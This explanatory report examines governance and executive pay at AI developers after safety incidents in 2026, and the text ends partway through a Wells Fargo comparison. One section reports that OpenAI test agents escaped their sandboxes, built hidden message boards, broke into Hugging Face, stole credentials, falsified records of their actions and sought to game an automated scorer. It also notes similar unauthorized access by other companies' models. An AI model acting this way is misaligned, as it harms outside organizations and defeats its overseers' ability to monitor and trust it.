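# How outside pressure affects AI developers' governance and executive pay after safety incidents

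## AI developers, who governs them, and the safety incidents of 2026

Corporate governance is the set of rules that divide power over a company among its owners, directors and managers. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, these rules determine who can dismiss a chief executive, tighten the conditions for testing a model, or cut an executive's pay after something goes wrong. After a safety incident (an event in which an AI system, or the way a company tested or deployed it, caused or nearly caused harm or unauthorized action), investors, regulators, courts, employees and the public may press the company to change. Their success depends partly on the incident and partly on who holds the votes.

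### How a company is governed

Shareholders own an ordinary US corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, usually once a year, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The board also sets top executives' pay, normally through a compensation committee of a few directors. A shareholder who dislikes how the company tests its products therefore cannot order a change, but she can vote against the directors, sell her shares or, in some cases, sue.

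Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means the law requires them to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those they run it for. In an ordinary company, those are the shareholders. If directors breach that duty, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any damages go to the company, so the shareholder gains only through the value of her shares.

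A clawback recovers pay that an executive has already received. Malus cancels pay that the company has awarded but not yet handed over, which is usually easier because the company doesn't have to recover any money. Most listed US companies must hold an advisory say-on-pay vote, in which shareholders approve or reject executive pay. The board may still pay the full amount if shareholders reject it.

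Outside investors have the most influence when their votes are proportional to their ownership. CII (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of US pension funds and other large investors, treats "one share, one vote" as a basic principle because a single class of voting stock keeps the board accountable to every shareholder. Many technology companies instead issue founder share classes, which carry extra votes, so that a founder can own a minority of the company and still decide its board elections. The Next Web (2026) describes this arrangement as common among major US technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet. When one holder or group has most of the power to elect a listed company's directors, the stock exchange classes it as a controlled company and exempts it from some governance rules, including the requirements that most directors be independent of management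 and that independent directors set executive pay.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. The form changes the directors' duty but does not change shareholders' voting rights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC whose purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic has argued that the form is not enough, because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

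### Who elects the boards of the main developers

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors | No |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | Yes, since November 2026 |
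| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for a class of shares that the founders mostly hold | Yes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, among whom chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, among whom Elon Musk can elect the whole board | Yes, through SpaceX |

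Microsoft is the only one of the six developers without a founder, trust or nonprofit that has special voting power. Meta is a controlled company because its chief executive holds a majority of the votes, according to a Reuters report relayed by Multibagg AI, although most of its directors have remained independent.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock deal that made it a wholly owned subsidiary, as Asianet Newsable's *SpaceXAI Drops New Logo* recounts. In May Musk announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and sell its products under the name SpaceXAI. Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means* treats this as corporate tidying before SpaceX sold shares to the public. The governance that matters is therefore now that of SpaceX, which its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) identifies as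 a Texas corporation. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in June. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering. A later and less authoritative estimate, in NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026), gives him about 82% of the votes on roughly 42% of the equity. SpaceX told investors in its draft registration statement that Musk would elect a majority of the board through his own class of shares and the remaining directors through his share of the combined vote.

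Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders, and Anthropic is a controlled company, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains.

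OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has no public shareholders yet, though it reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can require safeguards or halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's change of structure, traces both powers to the restructuring commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

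### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, running commands and using software tools. OpenAI described how the break-in unfolded in a technical report dated 26 August 2026.

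The trouble began in training, where OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to control any route to the internet. To install software, the agents used an internal package store called Artifactory, which many of them accessed with the same credentials. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the store asking others to upload it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an unsanctioned message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time.

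On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic probing of machines for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

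The agents kept going until their traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise and took the service down. They rebuilt it that day and the next, closing several of the security holes. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that it existed or what it meant. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

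Within about a day, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet. Some of them had trained while the first message board was running, and these agents now built another out of folder names. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face production server for the first time, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 production machines, taken internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

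METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board, which exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, but the company had switched off safeguards that its public products carry so that it could measure the models' full ability.

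On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had contacted law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure led responders to begin shutting ExploitGym down. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

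Published accounts differ on when the message board began because there was more than one. METR, whose review concentrates on 7 to 13 July, dates the main board to the evening of 8 July and mentions another about five hours older. The May date refers to an earlier board, which disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory. In OpenAI's timeline, the first file that an agent is known to have written to the store dates from 20 April. The May and June dates matter more than the July ones for judging the company's leaders, because they establish when somebody could have stopped the tests.

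There is little independent evidence on that question. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or remedies. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged having been aware that its handling of the review might discourage other companies from inviting one, though it stands by its findings. The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI itself is the main source on the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The company grants that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the same material and states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

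### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the company accidentally left them in an environment without a sandbox, according to Not For Private Gain. Meta's models did the same after the same kind of mistake. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder, which would include Google but doesn't link it to any particular break-in. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the worst in scope, sophistication and impact. That is a critic's judgment, but the scale METR documented gives it some support. The full extent may not be known yet, since OpenAI spent the following months reviewing its agents' activity and notifying other organizations whose infrastructure they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question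 the company's commitment to safety*.

### From an incident to a consequence

Outside pressure changes how a developer is run only if the incident becomes known, someone with power over the company acts on it, and the company replaces someone, changes a rule or adjusts a payment.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders only after the victim had gone public and an unrelated alert had turned up matching credentials. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, there might have been nothing to match. The agents had also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small but successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Inside OpenAI, what responders saw on 27 June had still not reached the leaders of incident response by 6 July. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish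 whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had heard of the earlier failures.

Who can force change varies by company. A large enough group of investors could replace Microsoft's directors, but the same group would need Musk's agreement at SpaceX and the Foundation's at OpenAI. Regulators and courts can also compel a company to act, and California's attorney general is trying to do so with a suit filed against OpenAI on 16 November (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Employees and the public usually have no such authority, so they have to persuade someone who does or make the company's position hard enough to maintain that its leaders give way.

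In its technical report, OpenAI announced changes to its rules. Its plan of action covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend) and incident response, and it includes clearer authority to pause or terminate a test. Executive pay and board membership are not among the plan's headings. Their absence proves little, because an engineering report is an unlikely place to address them. The compensation committee would have to make any pay cut, and whoever appoints the directors would have to replace the board.

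## What leaders are paid and own, and how pay can be tied to safety

To penalize a chief executive after a safety failure, a board can cut only salary, bonus and share awards that the executive has yet to earn in full. The effect of such a cut depends on what else the executive owns. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta hold shares worth far more than any year's pay, while the hired chief executives of Google and Microsoft depend much more on new awards. Sam Altman earns a small salary at OpenAI and owns almost none of the company.

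### Pay and shareholdings

| Chief executive | Reported pay | Shares owned |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | $76,001 salary in 2024 | No direct stake |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $17.96 million in 2025 | About 245 million shares, worth $20.4 billion at the price in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet (Google) | $10.9 million in 2025 | Less than 1% of the company |
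| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | $96.5 million in the year to June 2025 | Less than 1% of the company |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | $1 salary, plus security costs | About 13% of the company |

Amodei's $17.96 million consisted of $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in restricted stock units, $4.03 million in stock options and $4.01 million in other compensation, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of one share that "vests" once the executive meets certain conditions. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Most of the other compensation was $2.75 million for personal security and $1.15 million from a share buyback. The four components make up the total, so Amodei received no separate cash bonus. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, received $16.41 million, structured in the same way.

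Anthropic raised both salaries from $700,000 to $915,000 in January 2026 and to $1.38 million in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. It also granted its top executives new share awards in 2026. These vest if the executive stays and the IPO registration takes effect, and neither condition concerns safety. The company told investors that it pays mostly in shares to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Anthropic may still have a safety measure or a broad clawback elsewhere in its pay policy.

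The founders' annual pay is tiny next to the value of their shares. Amodei had about 245.3 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express, and each of the other six co-founders had between 241 million and 245 million. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares* gives a lower figure for Amodei, about 240.6 million, from the company's original October filing. The higher count somewhat overstates his personal stake because it includes some options and RSUs, and shares he can vote on other people's behalf.

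At the IPO price of $83, Amodei's holding was worth about $20.4 billion. Anthropic as a whole was worth about $1.1 trillion at that price based on shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may have to issue under options and other awards, according to The Tech Portal. Amodei therefore owns between 1.4% and 1.9% of the company. The co-founders' joint voting share adds nothing to these figures because it has no economic rights under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That added about $7 billion on paper to Amodei's holding, roughly 5,000 times his new annual salary.

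CEO Dario Amodei and the other founders will give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. The remaining fifth of Amodei's shares was worth about $4 billion at the IPO price.

Annual totals can also mislead at companies with hired chief executives. Companies count a share award in the year they grant it, so a chief executive's pay can look low in a year without a new grant. Alphabet reported $10.9 million for Pichai in 2025, of which $8.8 million was for his security. The SEC, the US securities regulator, also requires a measure called "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested shares. By that measure, Pichai earned $213.9 million, according to The Straits Times. Nadella's total at Microsoft included roughly $84 million in share awards, and most of the rest was a cash bonus.

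Zuckerberg takes no bonus or share awards, which leaves Meta's directors almost nothing to withhold from him. Elon Musk's position is similar. SpaceX, which owns xAI, paid him $54,080 in 2025. It has also promised him more shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. Neither goal depends on how safely xAI tests or releases its models.

### Why Altman's lack of equity matters

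Altman confirmed in a *Vanity Fair* interview that he still holds no direct equity in OpenAI (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. His salary rose from $73,546 in 2023 to $76,001 in 2024, according to Kenh14's *Mức lương của CEO OpenAI thấp hơn nhiều nhân viên*, a Vietnamese news report on the published figures. His colleagues have far more exposure to OpenAI's share value. Kenh14 puts employees' average share compensation at $1.5 million in 2025, and NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts co-founder Greg Brockman's stake at nearly $30 billion.

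Altman now regrets taking no equity. He told *Vanity Fair* that the choice had been "trust-destroying" because most people do not think about the world that way. He later said publicly that he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take some.

If OpenAI's value falls, Altman loses almost nothing directly, so investors can't rely on his financial interests matching theirs. His fortune lies in other companies, including Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion, and he might gain if OpenAI made a deal with one of them that was poor for OpenAI. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock-market listing to bring closer scrutiny of such conflicts.

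Altman's lack of a stake in OpenAI is partly an advantage for safety, because he gains almost nothing through shares by releasing a model early. He has also said that OpenAI will put its mission first even if its share price "falls a lot" after a listing. But he has other motives. When *Vanity Fair* asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and spoke of the most interesting and impactful job in the world. A board that wanted to penalize him would achieve very little by cutting his $76,000 salary and much more by removing him from the job.

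If OpenAI's value fell, the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, would bear much of the loss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion.

### Putting safety into the bonus

Few companies include AI in their executive incentives, and those that do mostly reward its use. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty (2026) reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements, the documents that listed companies send shareholders before their annual votes. Haggerty works for Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises boards on pay. He found 58 companies, about 2%, that had put AI into executive incentives. Of these, 12% had an explicit AI metric, 60% included AI in broader goals for technology or business change, and 28% considered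 it when judging an executive's individual performance.

Most of the 58 reward AI adoption, skill building and changes to how the business works. One industrial company replaced the environmental, social and governance part of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption and use, worth roughly 5% of the plan. A few companies use measures closer to safety. A financial services company includes AI governance alongside adoption and deployment, and another organization assesses an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. Haggerty gives no example of a company that cuts pay because an AI system caused harm. His count is weak evidence about the leading developers, because most listed companies use AI without building it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet listed.

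A compensation committee that did want to reward safety could start with the bonus formula. Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $5 million, with 10% based on safety and 90% on business goals. If she scores zero on safety, she loses $0.5 million. But if she earns 120% of the business portion, she receives $5.4 million, which is more than her target despite the safety failure.

The committee also has to choose what to count, and this determines how the executive can game the measure. If it counts incidents, she and her staff have a reason to report fewer of them. They can log an alert as a technical fault, or treat two related break-ins as one. They also have less reason to look for incidents, since a developer with poor monitoring would score well by missing them. For a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, for example, OpenAI could not have counted it, because the company did not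 yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The committee could reward measures of safety work, such as the share of tests that run in a properly isolated environment or the time between an alert and containment. These are harder to improve by not reporting incidents, though management can still pick easy tests or start timing late. Haggerty describes a similar weakness in adoption metrics, which can reward a company for rolling out AI tools that its staff barely use. The committee can limit the problem by having someone outside the executive's chain of command collect the figures. It can also impose a smaller penalty for an incident the company found and disclosed itself than for one an outsider discovered.

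A gate is stricter because the executive must meet a minimum condition to receive any bonus. The committee might decide that she gets nothing for a year in which one of the company's AI systems gains unauthorized access to another organization, however much revenue the company earns. But the whole $5 million then depends on whether an event meets the definition, so she has a strong reason to argue that the access was authorized, or to keep the evidence from the committee. Once she has failed the condition, a second incident that year does not reduce her bonus further. Directors who find a complete loss too harsh may also look for a reason not to apply the gate.

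With a downward modifier, the committee calculates the bonus from business results, then multiplies it by a factor that reflects the safety record, for example between 0.5 and 1. A factor of 0.7 would reduce a $5.4 million bonus to $3.78 million. Unlike the reduction from a poor safety score with a 10% weight, this reduction grows with the rest of the bonus, and the committee can adjust it to the seriousness of the failure. But the committee must use its judgment, often relying on information from the managers whose pay is at stake. The executive can argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, and a sympathetic committee can return the money through a larger award the following year.

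At Anthropic, that judgment would fall to a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors and chaired by Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Financial Express. From its 2027 annual meeting, Anthropic will grant each outside director shares worth $325,000 a year, in addition to $100,000 in cash, so committee members will also have a personal interest in the share price. The Amodeis received no cash bonus for 2025. If the committee kept to that pattern, it would have to attach any safety condition to their share awards.

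### Delaying, cancelling and recovering pay

The consequences of a bad decision may emerge long after the company has paid that year's bonus. Deferral lets the company hold some of the money for longer. The committee might pay the $5 million in three equal parts over three years, on a schedule it sets when it makes the award. Each payment depends only on the passage of time, so deferral alone doesn't penalize anyone for a failure. An executive can weaken deferral by negotiating a larger award to make up for the wait, or a contract that speeds up vesting if she leaves.

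Anthropic agreed to severance terms in October 2026. Each co-founder terminated in specified circumstances would receive up to 24 months of base salary, or about $2.8 million at the current rate, and their time-based share awards would vest early, according to NDTV Profit. For the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, the severance terms apply if the company dismisses him without cause or he leaves for good reason. If "cause" doesn't include serious negligence in testing, an executive could lose the job over a safety incident and still leave with shares that the board might otherwise have cancelled.

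The committee can cancel deferred pay (known as malus) only after events listed in the award's terms, such as misconduct, poor supervision or serious harm to people outside the company. It then investigates and decides how much to cancel. The amount it can cancel depends on how much pay is still outstanding. At the end of 2025, Amodei had 1,717,000 unvested RSUs, equal to only about 0.7% of the shares he held the following September. Anthropic has since granted him more, but malus does not apply to the shares the founders already own. Rao joined in 2024 and had about 8.2 million unvested options at the end of 2025. The company valued them at about $134 million, more than 180 times his pay for that year.

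An executive facing malus benefits from delay, because awards may vest in the meantime. In the Hugging Face case, an award that vested in late May, after the agents had begun leaving each other notes, would have reached the executive about two months before OpenAI disclosed its part. The committee can reserve the right to freeze vesting when it opens an investigation, but the executive then has a reason to delay the investigation, so the decision to open one should not depend on her.

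A clawback can have the same trigger as malus, but it recovers pay the executive has already received, and she may have spent the money, paid tax on it or left the company. If she refuses to repay it, the directors must choose between suing her and letting her keep it. A lawsuit would draw attention to the failure and to how well they supervised her, which gives them a reason to settle quietly. She can also protect herself in advance by agreeing only to a narrow trigger, such as fraud or a criminal conviction, which a reckless but lawful release would not meet.

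Holding periods avoid some of these disputes because nobody has to establish fault. The committee requires the executive to keep her shares for several years after they vest, ideally including some time after she leaves. If an accident lowers the company's value, she takes the loss. So that she can't avoid it, the committee also has to restrict borrowing against the shares and hedging, which would let her gain elsewhere when the shares fall. A holding period does not work for an accident that barely affects the share price or that comes to light only after the period ends.

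Anthropic's co-founders agreed not to sell shares for up to 365 days after the IPO, according to The Tech Portal. Companies usually arrange such lock-ups to keep early holders from selling many shares at once, but this one also works as a short holding period. If a serious incident becomes public during the lock-up, the founders won't have been able to sell beforehand. The restriction expires by November 2027, so it won't stop them from selling if the company releases dangerous models after that.

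### The SEC's clawback rule

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must already have one kind of clawback policy, but a safety failure does not trigger it. The SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022, directs the exchanges to require a policy that applies after an accounting restatement, when a company has to correct published financial statements that materially broke the reporting rules. This includes correcting errors that were small in earlier years but would distort the current year's accounts if the company left them alone or corrected them all at once.

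The company then reviews the incentive pay each executive officer received in the three completed financial years before the date it had to prepare the restatement. It recalculates that pay using the corrected figures and recovers any excess, before tax. Suppose an executive received a $5 million bonus based on revenue, and the corrected revenue would have earned her $3 million. She owes $2 million, even if she had no part in the error and has since left. The board can decline to pursue her only in narrow circumstances, such as if recovery would cost more than it would bring in. The company may not insure her against the loss.

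Suppose instead that her AI system breaks into another company while the accounts remain accurate. The rule requires no recovery, even if her company's share price falls by half. A safety failure could lead to a recovery only indirectly, by exposing an accounting error that led to a restatement, such as a known legal liability wrongly left out of the accounts.

The rule also covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial reporting measure, such as share price or total shareholder return. It excludes salary, shares that vest only with time, and bonuses that depend only on a safety score. Anthropic's listing brings it under the rule, which has no exemption for controlled companies. But RSUs that vest with continued service and the start of an IPO registration don't depend on a financial reporting measure, so Anthropic would not have to recover them after a restatement. OpenAI has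 no listed shares, so the rule doesn't apply to it. A company's board can choose to adopt a broader clawback that covers safety failures.

### When ownership deters risk

Suppose the invented executive owns 1% of her company, and releasing a model before the safety tests are complete would add $10 billion to the company's value. Her shares would gain $100 million. If the early release gave her a 10% chance of losing her $5 million bonus, her expected loss would be $0.5 million, and the gain would be 200 times as large. Even if she were certain to lose the bonus, she would still gain $95 million.

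In general, the bonus alone deters her only if

p × B > s × V

where B is the bonus, p is the probability of losing it, s is the share of the company that she owns and V is the value that the hurried release adds. With these figures, the bonus is enough only for someone who owns less than 0.005% of the company. A bonus penalty may therefore work on a hired manager with few shares, such as the head of a testing team, and make almost no difference to a founder.

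An accident would also reduce the value of her shares. Let q be the additional probability of an accident because of the hurry, L the resulting fall in the company's value, and r the probability that the board cancels her bonus after an accident (so that p = q × r). She does better by waiting if

q × (s × L + r × B) > s × V

This example assumes that q is 10% and that the board always cancels the bonus after an accident. If an accident would cut the company's value by $50 billion, her expected loss is $50 million on her shares and $0.5 million on her bonus, well below her $100 million gain. If it would cut the value by $150 billion, her expected loss on the shares alone is $150 million, so she has good reason to wait. The break-even point is a fall of $99.5 billion, compared with $100 billion without any bonus penalty, so the threat to her bonus barely changes her decision.

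If the bonus is negligible, s drops out of the condition and leaves q × L > V. A larger stake raises the amounts on both sides but doesn't change which is greater, so the executive takes the risk of a hurried release only when it is a good bet for shareholders. This means ownership helps shareholders who worry that a manager will gamble with their money, but it does much less for anyone else.

The calculation assumes she keeps her shares. If she sells half of them after the release and before the accident, she receives the full $100 million gain but has only half as much left to lose. Her expected loss from a $150 billion fall drops to $75 million, so she again expects to profit from hurrying. A holding period restores the deterrent by preventing the sale. New stock options weaken it, because an option gains value when the share price rises but its value can't fall below zero.

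Applied to Amodei, the same arithmetic implies that every $10 billion Anthropic gains or loses changes his holding by roughly $140 million to $185 million. Giving 80% of it to charity reduces his personal gain and loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which choice pays better. He promised on the day of the IPO to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". If a delay lets a competitor get ahead, keeping that promise could cost him far more on paper than any bonus he might lose by breaking it. (The formula also treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained. A founder with most of his wealth in one company may be more cautious than that.)

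Share ownership is least effective at preventing harm to outsiders. Suppose the accident would do $20 billion of damage to the company's own business and $200 billion of damage to other people, and the company would pay for only a tenth of the outside harm. Its value would fall by $40 billion. At a 10% probability, shareholders expect to lose $4 billion and gain $10 billion, so the executive expects to make $60 million on her shares. The expected damage to everyone is $22 billion, more than twice what the release adds to the company's value. The release might also benefit customers, but those benefits would have to exceed $12 billion to justify the risk. If the company had to pay for all the harm, its value would fall by $220 billion and her expected loss would be $220 million, so she would wait.

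Even full liability has a limit, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the hurried release has a 1-in-200 chance of causing an accident that destroys it, shareholders' expected loss is $5 billion, whether the accident does $1 trillion or $50 trillion of harm to the public. That loss is half of what they gain from the release, so an executive who cared only about expected returns would go ahead, although one who feared losing her whole $10 billion stake might refuse.

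A pay penalty could in principle make up the difference, but it would have to be very large. In the example with $200 billion of outside harm, the executive expects to gain $60 million from her shares. If the harm has a 10% probability, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million to change her mind. By comparison, Amodei's 2025 grant of RSUs was worth about $143 million at the IPO price.

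## What has happened to executive pay after safety failures

News coverage and published pay figures up to late November 2026 contain no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI cut an executive's pay, withheld a bonus, recovered past pay or added a safety condition to pay because of safety incidents in 2026. A search for pay cuts and clawbacks at OpenAI found only staff dismissals. The evidence for Anthropic is press coverage of its IPO prospectus, which describes rising salaries and new share awards but no penalty.

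The lack of reported pay cuts is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI is private and does not have to publish what its executives earn. Listed companies whose financial year ends in December normally report a year's pay the following spring, so a cut that Google or Meta made in late 2026 might not become public until 2027.

The dismissals that made the news involved safety staff. OpenAI fired three of them in the autumn of 2026, including two who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, and neither side described the firings as a penalty for the attack. OpenAI has also limited its options on pay. In 2024, after a dispute over exit agreements, it promised never to take away vested equity, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from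 controversial exit agreements*. The promise was addressed to former employees, but an executive facing a clawback would probably cite it.

Other companies have cut pay after serious failures, and the results give some idea of what a developer's board could do.

### Microsoft

Microsoft develops AI, but the incidents that led it to tie pay to security were two break-ins by human hackers. In mid-2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group linked to Russian intelligence had guessed the password of an old test account and then read senior executives' email.

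The pressure on Microsoft came mainly from the federal government. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the Chinese intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had already launched the Secure Future Initiative, a security program that its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* presents as a response to growing cyber threats. A month after the panel's report, Microsoft promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on security. Brad Smith, the company's president, told a House committee in June that a third of the individual performance part of their bonuses would depend on security.

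Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year to June 2024. He received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. The cut took about 6% off his total pay, which still rose to $79.1 million, from $48.5 million the year before, because his share awards had grown.

The permanent change is smaller still. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) sets out the bonus formula for the following year. Nadella's target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million. Financial results determined 70% of it, and security, culture, and a combined category for products and customers determined 10% each. The board could score each of those three categories from 0% to 200%, so security was worth $750,000 at target and $1.5 million at most.

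Microsoft's board gave Satya Nadella 140% of the target for security, worth $1.05 million. A score of zero would have reduced his total pay of $96.5 million by about 1%. Most of that total came from performance share awards, which depended on revenue growth in cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, with an adjustment for shareholder returns. Security was not a factor in those awards. Microsoft's clawback policy covers misconduct as well as accounting restatements, but presumably not a security failure without misconduct.

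The board's reasons for the 140% score were mostly about effort. It credited Nadella with dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the security program and with helping more than 700 rural hospitals. It also cited quantifiable progress in areas such as identity systems and threat detection, but its explanation gave no figures for that progress. Shareholders therefore can't easily tell what would have earned him a lower score, such as 80%. The directors also considered Nadella's evaluation of his own performance and the views of his senior executives.

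Nadella's bonus recovered quickly. It was $9.56 million in 2025, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025), which notes that Microsoft had not previously used security to measure executive performance. In the year to June 2026, his total pay fell about 6% to $90.6 million. His bonus rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* (2026), so the fall must have come from his share awards, which dropped to $77.5 million. The rise in his bonus conflicts with a report, relayed in Constantin's *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (2026), that weaker Xbox revenue had pulled it down.

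Microsoft's security record since then is mixed. In July 2025, weeks after the first year of the new formula ended, hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint server software to break into hundreds of organizations, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. An earlier Microsoft patch had not fully fixed the flaws. The attack fell within the 2026 financial year, when Nadella's bonus went up. The board may have marked down his security score and still paid him more for other results, since security counts for a tenth of the bonus.

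### Wells Fargo

The largest recoveries among these cases were at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney over roughly two million accounts that staff might have opened without permission. It had fired about 5,300 employees over five years, but Carrie Tolstedt, who ran their division, was about to retire with shares and options worth tens of millions of dollars.

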